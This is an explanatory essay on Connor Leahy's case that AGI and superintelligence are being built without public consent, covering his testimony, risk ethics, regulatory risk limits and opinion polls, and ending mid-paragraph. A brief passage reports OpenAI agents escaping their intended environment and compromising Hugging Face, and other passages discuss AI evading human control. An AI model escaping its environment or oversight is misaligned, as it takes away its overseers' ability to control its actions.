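# Connor Leahy's argument that AGI development lacks democratic consent

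## What Leahy argues, and where

Connor Leahy is a German-American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and campaigner. He argues that a handful of private companies are exposing everyone to a risk of extinction by developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that nobody has asked the public whether it accepts that risk. His argument combines a forecast about what AGI will do with a claim about who may decide to build it, and a reader can accept either one without the other.

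Leahy came to this position from building models himself. In 2019, as a student, he set up a training run in his dormitory room for a model similar to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had at first declined to release in full. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, an open-source research collective that published some of the earliest freely available large language models. In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, which he led until 2026. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he would become US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had already advised, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

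Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at all relevant mental tasks. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Leahy does not think development would pause for long at AGI. A machine that can do any intellectual job can do AI research, and because software is cheaper and faster than brains, it would improve itself far more quickly than people could. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* gives this as the expected route to superintelligence.

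### From Bletchley to Ottawa

Leahy spent October 2023 calling for a moratorium on AGI and accusing the large AI companies of trying to escape government oversight. He was one of about a hundred people invited to the first global AI Safety Summit, which the British government was preparing to hold at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. He campaigned alongside ControlAI, a group formed that month. They objected to "responsible scaling policies", the companies' own promises to add safeguards as their models grew more powerful. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes these policies as freedom to scale without limits. It takes credit for keeping any endorsement of them out of the summit's communiqué, but offers no evidence that the campaign caused the omission.

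The complaint at this stage was that companies were taking over the regulator's job by drafting their own safety commitments and then persuading governments to adopt them. ControlAI calls this "capturing regulatory efforts under cover of self-regulation". Public opinion was already part of the case, and Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another advocacy group, noted at the time that ControlAI had a YouGov poll to cite.

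A year later, in *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues set out the whole case for readers with no technical background. They argue that developers make progress by adding resources, not by understanding more. Because no theory of intelligence predicts where that progress will stop, they take the rapid rise in AI's abilities so far as the best guide. In their view, once AI can do every task that a person does at a computer, it can do AI research, and it soon becomes too powerful for humans to control. Such systems would destroy people through indifference, much as humans have driven other species extinct. Making them safe would take breakthroughs that nobody has made, and the companies in the race have co-opted many of the efforts to restrain them.

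That argument is about danger. In their summary, the authors do not use the words "consent" or "democracy". They call instead for global governance mature enough to develop technology "conscientiously and justly".

In *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (22 November 2024), a Future of Life Institute interview about the document, host Gus Docker asked Leahy whether people should never build AGI. Leahy answered that the choice belonged to humanity, or to democracy, and not to him. If he preferred one future to another, he said, he should get a vote and have his human rights respected. But if other people did not want to live in that future, "I don't think I should have the right to enforce that upon them". He said it would be morally evil, or very close to it, to settle the matter by building AGI first.

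Docker raised the usual objection that a company that holds back only hands the lead to a less careful rival. Leahy did not dispute the pressure. He said an executive caught in such a race should go to the president, the United Nations, the newspapers and the unions, and ask for help in stopping everybody at once. The race therefore does not excuse a company from seeking public consent, because even a company that cannot stop alone can ask for a public decision.

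Leahy asked listeners for something similar on a smaller scale, an hour or two a week and a polite email to a representative. As an example of what he called "civics," he described a man who sends his local legislators a weekly summary of AI news and had got three meetings out of it.

Leahy best summed up the argument on 1 December 2025, when he and his Conjecture co-founder Gabriel Alfour testified in Ottawa. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025), he spoke of the "completely unconscionable risks the unconsenting public is being exposed to" and called those responsible "private, oversightless and reckless actors". On 15 April 2026, now speaking for ControlAI, he repeated the passage to senators almost word for word, though the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026) has "non-consenting"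 instead of "unconsenting".

In the April statement, but not the December one, Leahy also warned of systems that "trustworthy, democratically elected institutions" could not control. This warning is about who controls the result, whereas consent concerns whether anyone may start the work. A project could meet either demand without the other. For example, a government could authorise a machine and then lose control of it.

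In another 2026 interview, Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he applied the argument to much more than extinction. Dating apps have changed how young people meet, he said, and "did we endorse that?" Social media companies, he added, shape how people talk to their friends and argue about politics, with "no democratic oversight". He declined to say whether the companies' choices were good or bad, and asked whether people were content to have these companies making them. He called AI the most acute case. So for Leahy, some objection to private power would remain even if the risk of extinction turned out to be small. That objection would be much weaker, because people can leave an app, and few would say that a society must vote on every new product that changes its customs.

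Between 2023 and 2026 Leahy's target narrowed from AGI to superintelligence. In the 2024 interview he still said that no private corporation should be building AGI, at least for the foreseeable future. In Ottawa he asked senators to prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors, such as AI that improves AI. ControlAI has moved the same way, and its main campaign since March 2025 has been about superintelligence. The change is one of emphasis, since Leahy was already discussing superintelligence before the Bletchley summit, in London Futurists' *The shocking problem of superintelligence, with Connor Leahy*. But the narrower demand is easier to accept. Leahy told the senators that he did not want to slow the building of data centres, because power would then shift to countries outside the West.

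He also went from addressing the delegates of one summit to addressing legislators and voters. In April 2026 he told the senators that his British colleagues had assembled a coalition of over 100 members of Parliament, and that polls across the West showed support for the same position.

### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. The companies' work towards superintelligence carries a serious risk of human extinction.
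2. That risk falls on everyone, including people with no part in the work.
3. Such a risk is permissible only with the consent of those exposed to it, or with democratic authorisation: permission from accountable public institutions on behalf of people who may individually disagree.
4. The companies have neither.
5. So their work is illegitimate, and governments should stop it.

Leahy states premise 1 in all his main appearances. In Ottawa he relied on the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and company chiefs said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He told the House of Commons committee that superintelligence poses this risk, but that is his interpretation, since the one-sentence statement does not use the word "superintelligence". He added that developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, and do not understand how they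 work.

Leahy told the committee that superintelligence is AI that surpasses all humans and is "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control". A company that hopes to build a controllable superintelligence could fairly object that this definition assumes what he needs to prove. His best reply is the comparison with nuclear reactors that he drew for the Senate committee. Before a reactor is built, its designer submits a detailed safety case, and the regulator issues a licence only after examining it. By that standard, the builder has to show that the machine is safe, so Leahy does not have to show that it will escape. He said in 2024 that AGI "kills everybody", but a risk well short of certainty would be enough for Premise 1.

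Leahy also states premise 2 himself. He told the senators that creating a superintelligence would directly threaten the lives of citizens in Canada, the United States and everywhere else, and ControlAI describes the people racing towards AGI as "a tiny minority putting everyone at risk". Premise 2 is hard to deny if one accepts premise 1.

The reconstruction has to add something in premise 3, because neither of Leahy's opening statements in Ottawa contains a general rule about when one person may put another at risk. Still, "unconsenting" is a criticism only if somebody owed the public a choice, and he comes close to saying so in the Future of Life Institute interview. He also leaves a large ambiguity there about whether consent must come from all of humanity or through a democratic decision. If every exposed person must consent, a single refusal stops the work, whereas a democratic decision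 would let a majority accept the risk on behalf of people who object to it. Leahy asked for both a vote and respect for his human rights, which suggests majority rule within limits, but he did not say what those limits are.

Leahy asserts premise 4 in two adjectives, calling the public "unconsenting" and the companies "oversightless". He also told the House committee that there were no legally binding AI safety regulations. That was close to true of Canada, where a bill that would have created an AI commissioner had lapsed, but it was too sweeping as a claim about the world, since the European Union had already passed its AI Act. Premise 4 can still hold, because a legislature can regulate AI without ever deciding that a risk of extinction is acceptable.

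Leahy told the senators that the main obstacle to action is that most people have never heard of these problems. People who have never heard of a risk cannot have knowingly agreed to it or refused it, so "unconsenting" here can mean at most that nobody has asked them.

The conclusion goes slightly further than the premises. Leahy says "unconscionable" where the reconstruction says "illegitimate", and he wants governments to make it illegal to attempt superintelligence. But if the work is wrong because nobody has permitted it, it only has to stop until somebody does. A permanent ban would need a further reason. Leahy seems to leave open the possibility that the work could be permitted later. He did not tell Docker that AGI must never exist, and when he advised the senators against building anything smarter than humans, he added that generations of great scientists could make a lot of progress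 on controlling it.

### The charge that companies are outrunning the law

In both Ottawa statements, Leahy also accused companies of trying to "outrun legislation" by spending hundreds of billions of dollars to reach superintelligence before the public and governments wake up. Both times, he said this was his opinion. Later in the April hearing, he told a senator without that qualification that technology companies go as fast as possible for this purpose while trying to slow lawmakers down.

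Leahy's evidence is mostly analogy. In the 2024 interview he compared AI companies to tobacco and oil firms that met every warning with a call for more studies and another committee. Voluntary commitments, he said, buy time in the same way. He also recalled a hearing at which, by his account, Senator Richard Blumenthal took an old warning about humanity's survival from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to be about jobs, and Altman agreed. If Leahy remembered it correctly, an executive understated a danger to a legislator, but that is little evidence of why the company moves fast. In December one of the two witnesses from Conjecture pointed to social media firms, which grew before governments could react and now spend heavily on lobbying. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns a different industry.

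Leahy also gives other reasons for the companies' haste. He told Docker that every firm in the race has an incentive to continue, that people who cared enough about the danger would already have left, and that some of those involved believe they are building utopia. ControlAI adds that they fear the wrong people will build AGI first. Companies with these motives would hurry even if no legislature existed. Internal documents linking a development schedule to a pending bill would be far better evidence, but Leahy cited none in either opening statement.

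The argument from consent does not depend on the accusation, because its premises concern what companies do and to whom, not why they do it. If premises 1 to 4 hold, a firm that welcomed regulation and worked slowly would still be imposing a risk that nobody had accepted.

The accusation does help against one possible reply. A company might say that legislatures know about its work and have permitted it by letting it continue. But if the work moves faster than a legislature can act, the legislature's silence is poor evidence of what it would allow, whatever the motive for the speed. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who testified beside Leahy in April, told the Senate committee that technology will always be ahead of the law, without attributing this to a plot.

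## When a risk to others requires their consent

According to Leahy's third premise, no one may expose others to a risk of extinction without consent or democratic authorisation. Whether that is reasonable depends on what counts as consent and on how much risk people may impose on one another without it.

Informed consent, which doctors seek before an operation, is agreement by someone who knows what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. Tacit consent is agreement inferred from conduct, as when a passenger agrees to pay the fare by boarding a bus. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they knew the facts, and it entitles a surgeon to operate on an unconscious stranger. The stranger has not agreed to anything, so hypothetical consent is a test of whether a risk is reasonable.

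The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a passenger and two close relatives whether to try jumping an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has not asked the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. He grants that nobody knows the odds with AI, and that both the possible good and the possible loss are far larger, but he thinks all these differences are reasons for more restraint. The larger possible good, however, weighs against restraint, since a cure for cancer is a better reason to take a risk than saving five minutes. The example also makes consent look easier to get than it is with AI, because the driver has only three people to ask.

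### Why asking everyone cannot be the rule

Motorists endanger pedestrians along their route, airliners endanger the people beneath them, and power stations endanger their neighbours, hardly any of whom agreed to the risk. If each of them had a right to refuse, one person could close a road or a power station. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with raising the question, for theories based on rights, of how small a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, ordinary life becomes impermissible, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

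Häggström accepts the difficulty. Following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, he writes that giving everyone a veto would amount to banning projects that affect many people. Anything weaker does not deserve to be called informed consent, because individuals could no longer opt out. So if Leahy means informed consent in the medical sense, his principle would forbid AGI, but it would also have forbidden the railways. Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue.

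Even if people give up the veto, builders cannot simply weigh the benefits against the harms. *Risk Ethics* points out that on a utilitarian calculation, a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another, and endangering yourself is morally no different from endangering somebody else. Most people do see a difference. If Leahy is right, AI researchers would die along with everyone else, but sharing the danger does not entitle them to impose it, just as it does not entitle the taxi driver to jump the bridge.

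The simplest repair is a threshold below which imposing a risk wrongs nobody. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that paralysis seems fatal to any such right unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies. Häggström would not object to a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of extinction, but he is uneasy at one in a million. For eight billion people, that means 8,000 expected deaths from a single product, though he distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who hopes AI will save people from other catastrophes, would tolerate any risk under 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below 50%.

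The exact threshold matters less for AI than this disagreement suggests. Someone who believes the risk is 10% does not have to choose between thresholds of 2% and one in a million, because 10% exceeds both.

Another repair is to compensate people. Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that outright prohibition is often indefensible, and that compensation for the harms of highly beneficial activities can help to produce a compromise. Motorists carry insurance for much the same reason. Nobody could be compensated after an extinction, so any compensation for AI would have to come beforehand, as a share in the gains. Some people would accept that bargain, but people differ in how much they have at stake. A terminally ill patient has less to lose from faster research than a healthy child does. Asking what people would hypothetically consent to may therefore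 produce no single answer, even if they all know the same facts.

Contractualists, who ask whether an action can be justified to each person it affects, have a related dispute over whether to judge a risk by the chance of harm each person faced beforehand or by the harm someone ends up suffering. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the second view as a serious option, while admitting that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. Road traffic is an example, since each person's risk is small but some deaths are practically certain. Extinction is different because it would harm everyone, leaving no lucky majority to enjoy the benefits.

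Governments mostly deal with power stations by regulating them. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of dangers from work, says a risk can be tolerable if it is properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically. HSE treats risks above a certain level as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It also believes the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. This framework is still central to the decisions of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator.

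For AI, regulation of this kind would mean a licence, as in the comparison with reactors that Leahy made to Canadian senators. Premise 3 would then no longer require everyone's agreement, only that a risk too large to ignore should go before a public body with the power to refuse it. That body could not refuse merely because some risk remained, since the people who impose risks also have rights, as Steigleder (2012) insists in *Risk and Rights*.

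### Hubinger's estimate and the British safety limit

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced he was leaving and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

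Spread evenly over ten years, 10% comes to about 1% a year. (For a constant yearly risk the exact figure is 1.05%, since 0.9895 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.9.) HSE's figures give a sense of scale:

| | Chance of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| Gas accidents in Great Britain, 1994–1999 | 1 in 1,510,000 |
| HSE's guideline for a "broadly acceptable" risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| HSE's limit for a risk imposed on the public | 1 in 10,000 |
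| HSE's limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Typical background risk, averaged over a lifetime | 1 in 100 |
| Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly | at least 1 in 100 |

So Hubinger's estimate is about 100 times the limit for the public. If he is right, AI roughly doubles an average person's risk of dying in a given year. The risk over the whole decade would have to be about 0.1% to come within the limit. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the risk is still about ten times the limit.

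The comparison depends on several assumptions. HSE expects assessments to rest on the best available scientific evidence, whereas Hubinger gave a personal judgement. Spreading the risk evenly across the years is also artificial. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so the danger presumably lies mostly in the later years, and some early years might fall within the limit. Hubinger's judgement also covered AI from every developer, while a regulator would normally examine one activity at a time. A single company would meet the limit only if it were responsible for less than about 1% of the total risk.

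HSE calls these figures guidelines to interpret with common sense. It says the limits "rarely bite", because public concern often matters far more in deciding what is unacceptable. It wrote them for hazards such as factories and power stations. For a major industrial site, HSE proposes a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on accidents that kill 50 people or more. A 1% yearly risk of killing eight billion people is 50 times that limit.

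The companies' best defence within this framework is the exception for special reasons. HSE observes that electricity kills some people every year and saves many more, and an AI that cured most diseases could cut the background risk of 1 in 100. But HSE's rules would require a company to convince someone else that the exception applies.

### Whether the risk is too speculative to count

Hubinger's figure is not unusual among prominent people in the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* includes remarks by Ilya Sutskever,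 a co-founder of OpenAI, who expected that AGI would by default treat people as people treat animals when building a highway, without asking their permission.

These figures are estimates, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often they kill their makers. One meaning of "risk" listed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a decision made with known probabilities, as opposed to one made under uncertainty. Axios notes that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. A sceptic may fairly ask why the intuitions of a company's staff should oblige it to give the public a vote.

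James O'Sullivan makes a similar case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that nobody yet understands what kind of systems the industry is building, so it is reckless to direct public money and attention towards one speculative future. Like Leahy, he objects that a small group of technologists is deciding everyone's future, but he says they can do so because of the belief that superintelligence is inevitable.

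Other sceptics look at who profits. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI as central to the companies' marketing, a phrase it takes from the journalist Brian Merchant. Merchant's more recent *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) argues that this narrative leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took the post for either a blunder or fear marketing.

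A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount a warning, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Some of the witnesses also seem to lack that motive. Coxon gave up his job, and someone trying to attract investors would be unlikely to say "we have no plan."

O'Sullivan's argument from ignorance is harder to answer. If developers had to prove that no imaginable catastrophe would happen, they would again be unable to act. The duty should therefore arise only when there is some evidence of risk. The builders' estimates provide it, because although they are poor evidence that the risk is 10%, they are good evidence that well-informed people cannot rule out a serious one. Häggström thinks developers should then have to show, before release, that the risk is small.

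Leahy cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and three of them were assigned to investigate. Their report found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. The physicists at least had equations to check. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and that further research was needed.

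The danger has also become less speculative since then. The month before Hubinger's post, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its development. The incident was still a very long way from extinction.

In a 2023 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, Leahy said that people who believe their company's work has a 10 or 20% chance of wiping out humanity, and do it anyway, should lose their keys like drunk drivers. This argument works well against Hubinger's employer, but it exempts an executive who sincerely thinks there is no risk, and it gives firms a reason to keep their researchers quiet. Police do not rely on a driver's own word that he is sober, and a duty to seek permission should likewise depend on all the evidence, not only on what the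 builders admit.

### Whether users have already agreed

More than a billion people use AI, and some defenders of AI companies treat this as tacit consent. Most of these people use chatbots voluntarily, and many plainly find them useful.

One reply is that users do not know what they are agreeing to. Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that leaders of the top laboratories see a 20% chance of extinction and asks whether eight billion people know it. This reply is weaker now that Coxon's post has drawn over 110 million views, because anyone who read it and kept using a chatbot knew of the warning. Some users have little choice, though, because they would fall behind at work without AI.

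Even a willing and well-informed user has agreed only to use the product. Asking a chatbot to correct your spelling does not mean you endorse a project to build superintelligence, just as buying petrol does not mean you agree to an oil spill. Subscribers help pay for the project and may bear some responsibility for it, but they cannot consent on behalf of people who do not subscribe.

Using AI also doesn't show consent to its risks, because people who refuse to use it are still in danger. A person who has never touched a chatbot would die in the same extinction as a daily user. David Hume raised a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. He wrote that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not freely accept the captain's rule by staying on board, when the only alternative is to jump into the sea.

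The same reasoning limits the complaint, made in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, that the companies never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. People can mostly decline to use chatbots, as they can with the dating apps that Leahy complains of.

### EleutherAI's open models

EleutherAI did not ask the public before releasing its language models either. Once people have copies of a model, its makers cannot recall it, so EleutherAI made the decision for everyone.

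If Leahy's principle applies only above some threshold of risk, it probably does not condemn EleutherAI's models themselves. In the 2023 podcast he said that agents built on GPT-4, a far stronger model than any EleutherAI had released, were not yet intelligent or coherent enough to be existentially dangerous. It is harder to say whether EleutherAI helped others towards something that would be. According to the podcast's introduction, it helped newcomers to machine learning improve their skills and learn about alignment. Open models let outsiders study the dangers but also spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. If contributing to the race is wrong, EleutherAI did wrong too, though it contributed much less than OpenAI.

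By then Leahy had changed his practice, and Conjecture kept its work closed. On the podcast he begged researchers to stop publishing. He said that if a powerful system that was safe only when handled carefully became open source, somebody would remove its safety measures and everyone would die. He also recalled a man who came to "our Discord server" years before ChatGPT and said he had connected an open-source language model to his computer's command line, and that it was trying to install software. Leahy was amused, but also asked the man what he was doing.

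Leahy did not say in that interview whether EleutherAI's own releases had been wrong. He can consistently defend them by saying that developers need to ask for consent only once a model is dangerous enough. But someone has to judge when a model reaches that point. Leahy does not trust AI companies to make that judgment themselves, yet EleutherAI's volunteers made it about their own models, and no regulator checked it.

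## What polls show about public agreement

At a hearing of the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications in April 2026, Senator Dawn Arnold asked Leahy whether there was "any buy-in anywhere in the world". He replied that polling numbers in basically any Western country were "very stark and very cross-partisan", and that people did not want AI smarter than humans. He also said that most people had never heard of these problems. If he is right on both points, the public has rejected something it knows very little about.

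The poll closest to Leahy's position is one that ControlAI commissioned. YouGov questioned 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent all adults. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives these levels of support:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Make developers prove that a system is safe before release | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute, a government body | 82% |
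| Prohibit AI that can break out of its environment | 75% |
| Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| License AI development | 71% |
| Prohibit AI that improves itself | 63% |
| Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

In *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, Perrigo (2025) reports that only 9% of respondents trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation.

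For a random sample of n people, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer. With 2,344 people, that is about 2 points for a share of 60% and slightly less for 87%. The real error may be larger, because people who join online panels are not a random sample. Even so, chance cannot explain the 27-point gap between the top and bottom of the table, which arose because the questions were different.

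The 87% is for a testing rule that few people would oppose in the abstract, while the 60% is for something close to the ban Leahy wants. That is still a solid majority, but ControlAI's results include neither the exact questions nor the share who answered "don't know", so the other 40% could be mostly opponents of a ban or mostly people with no opinion. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that the British public was "very clear about what they want", though support was much higher for testing than for a ban.

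### What other pollsters found

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral sponsor either. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence and released a poll alongside it. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the poll between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read a description, included in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), that defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read there that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

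Afterwards, 64% took one of two cautious positions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The second group wants roughly what Leahy described to the senators when he compared AI with nuclear reactors.

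Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying, based on this figure, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The fairer figure for opposition is 64%, because his 95% includes the 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous and about 11% who would let companies proceed through normal business.

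News organisations and universities have since found similar views, but less support for a halt. In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 US adults from a panel that NORC recruits at random. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. Leahy is right that opinion is cross-partisan if he means that majorities in both parties are worried, but the 22-point gap between them is sizeable.

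In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), US adults chose among four options for what AI companies should do. Stopping development of powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety was the choice of 30%, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concludes from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These questions were about AI in general, though, and a person could want chatbots to improve slowly and superintelligence never to arrive. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence when Bryson Gillette asked about it again shortly before the November midterm elections.

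*Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), a survey by ITIF, found that only 21% of UK adults thought creating superintelligence was a good idea. ITIF is a think tank that favours technological innovation, so it has little reason to help Leahy. Of the AI policies the survey tested, a ban on new AI research was the only one that more people opposed than supported. This is consistent with the 60% in ControlAI's poll, since a ban on all new research would also stop work on medical AI, but it suggests that support depends on keeping the ban narrow.

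More recent British surveys mostly concern ordinary uses of AI. NatCen, a social research organisation, found in 2024/25 that 72% of adults supported laws to regulate AI. In *UK Compass*, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. A government survey run from November 2025 to March 2026 found that 74% worried about AI giving inaccurate information (DSIT, 2026). None of these figures shows that people have considered the risk of extinction and refused to accept it.

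### How the alternatives change the answer

Sponsors choose the poll questions, and their choices affect the results. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of research on public attitudes, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when.

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, asking them to choose between pairs of policies. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that voters preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute concludes that voters who chose the ban were mostly rejecting the absence of rules. Support for a ban on local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included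 safety rules.

A poll that offers only a ban will overstate how many people prefer a ban to other policies. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But a voter who backs the bill might still prefer a licensing system if the poll offered one.

Leahy can fairly reply that the ban that lost was much broader than his. It covered every system more powerful than those of June 2026 until research proved them safe. The winning standards also required companies to prevent AI from evading human control. If Leahy is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, no company could meet that requirement, and the standard would work as a ban. Voters who chose standards may have assumed that companies could comply, but whether they can is a technical question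 that a poll can't settle.

A related objection is that people will agree to almost anything with "safety" in it. When the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed Europeans in 2023, 92% agreed that AI needs careful management, but 88% had already agreed in 2017, long before ChatGPT. That statement is hard to disagree with. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures also came from statements that people could agree or disagree with. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Support for oversight was lower, between 62% and 78%, when voters had to choose between two approaches.

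Americans also agree with both favorable and unfavorable statements about AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expected valuable ones. At least 21% must have expected both, which is reasonable but does not clearly mean that they refuse consent.

This objection is strongest against polls showing agreement of 80% or more. It does not explain Quinnipiac's finding that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", since that question named a downside. It also does not explain why the option of having no regulation lost every time the AI Policy Institute offered it.

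### Speed and the fear of China

Few people want fast or unregulated development, regardless of who conducts the poll. The highest figure below comes from a Fox News poll, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), that presented speed as a way to stay ahead of countries like China.

| Poll | People asked | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | Develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible | 5% |
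| Balara, December 2025 | US registered voters | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | US likely voters | No regulation, instead of mandatory standards | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | US likely voters | No regulation, instead of a ban | 17% |
| Labow, September 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too slowly | 8% |

In June 2026, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) also found that three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a plurality considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater danger to American safety than rapid development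 at home.

When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, however, most choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In an earlier poll by the same firm, a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

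Leahy would say this is the wrong choice to offer, because he wants an international agreement that binds China too. That idea has some support, though less than most safety measures. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% backed international coordination on AI and 26% opposed it.

### Whether people care enough for it to matter

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, rather than what they say when asked about it. A person can tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal and never think about it again. Dreksler and colleagues make the general point that opinions do not translate directly into behavior.

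AI has become more prominent, and in June 2026, 74% of likely voters expected it to become a more important political issue, although that doesn't mean they will vote on it. Much of the public's concern also differs from Leahy's. More than half of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents, while a third worried more about the agents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an interview with a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear was that a line of self-driving trucks would take his job. He may well have told the pollsters that AI was moving too fast, but he would have meant something quite different from Leahy.

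Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how people respond to news that AI could cause human extinction. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that only the content would differ.

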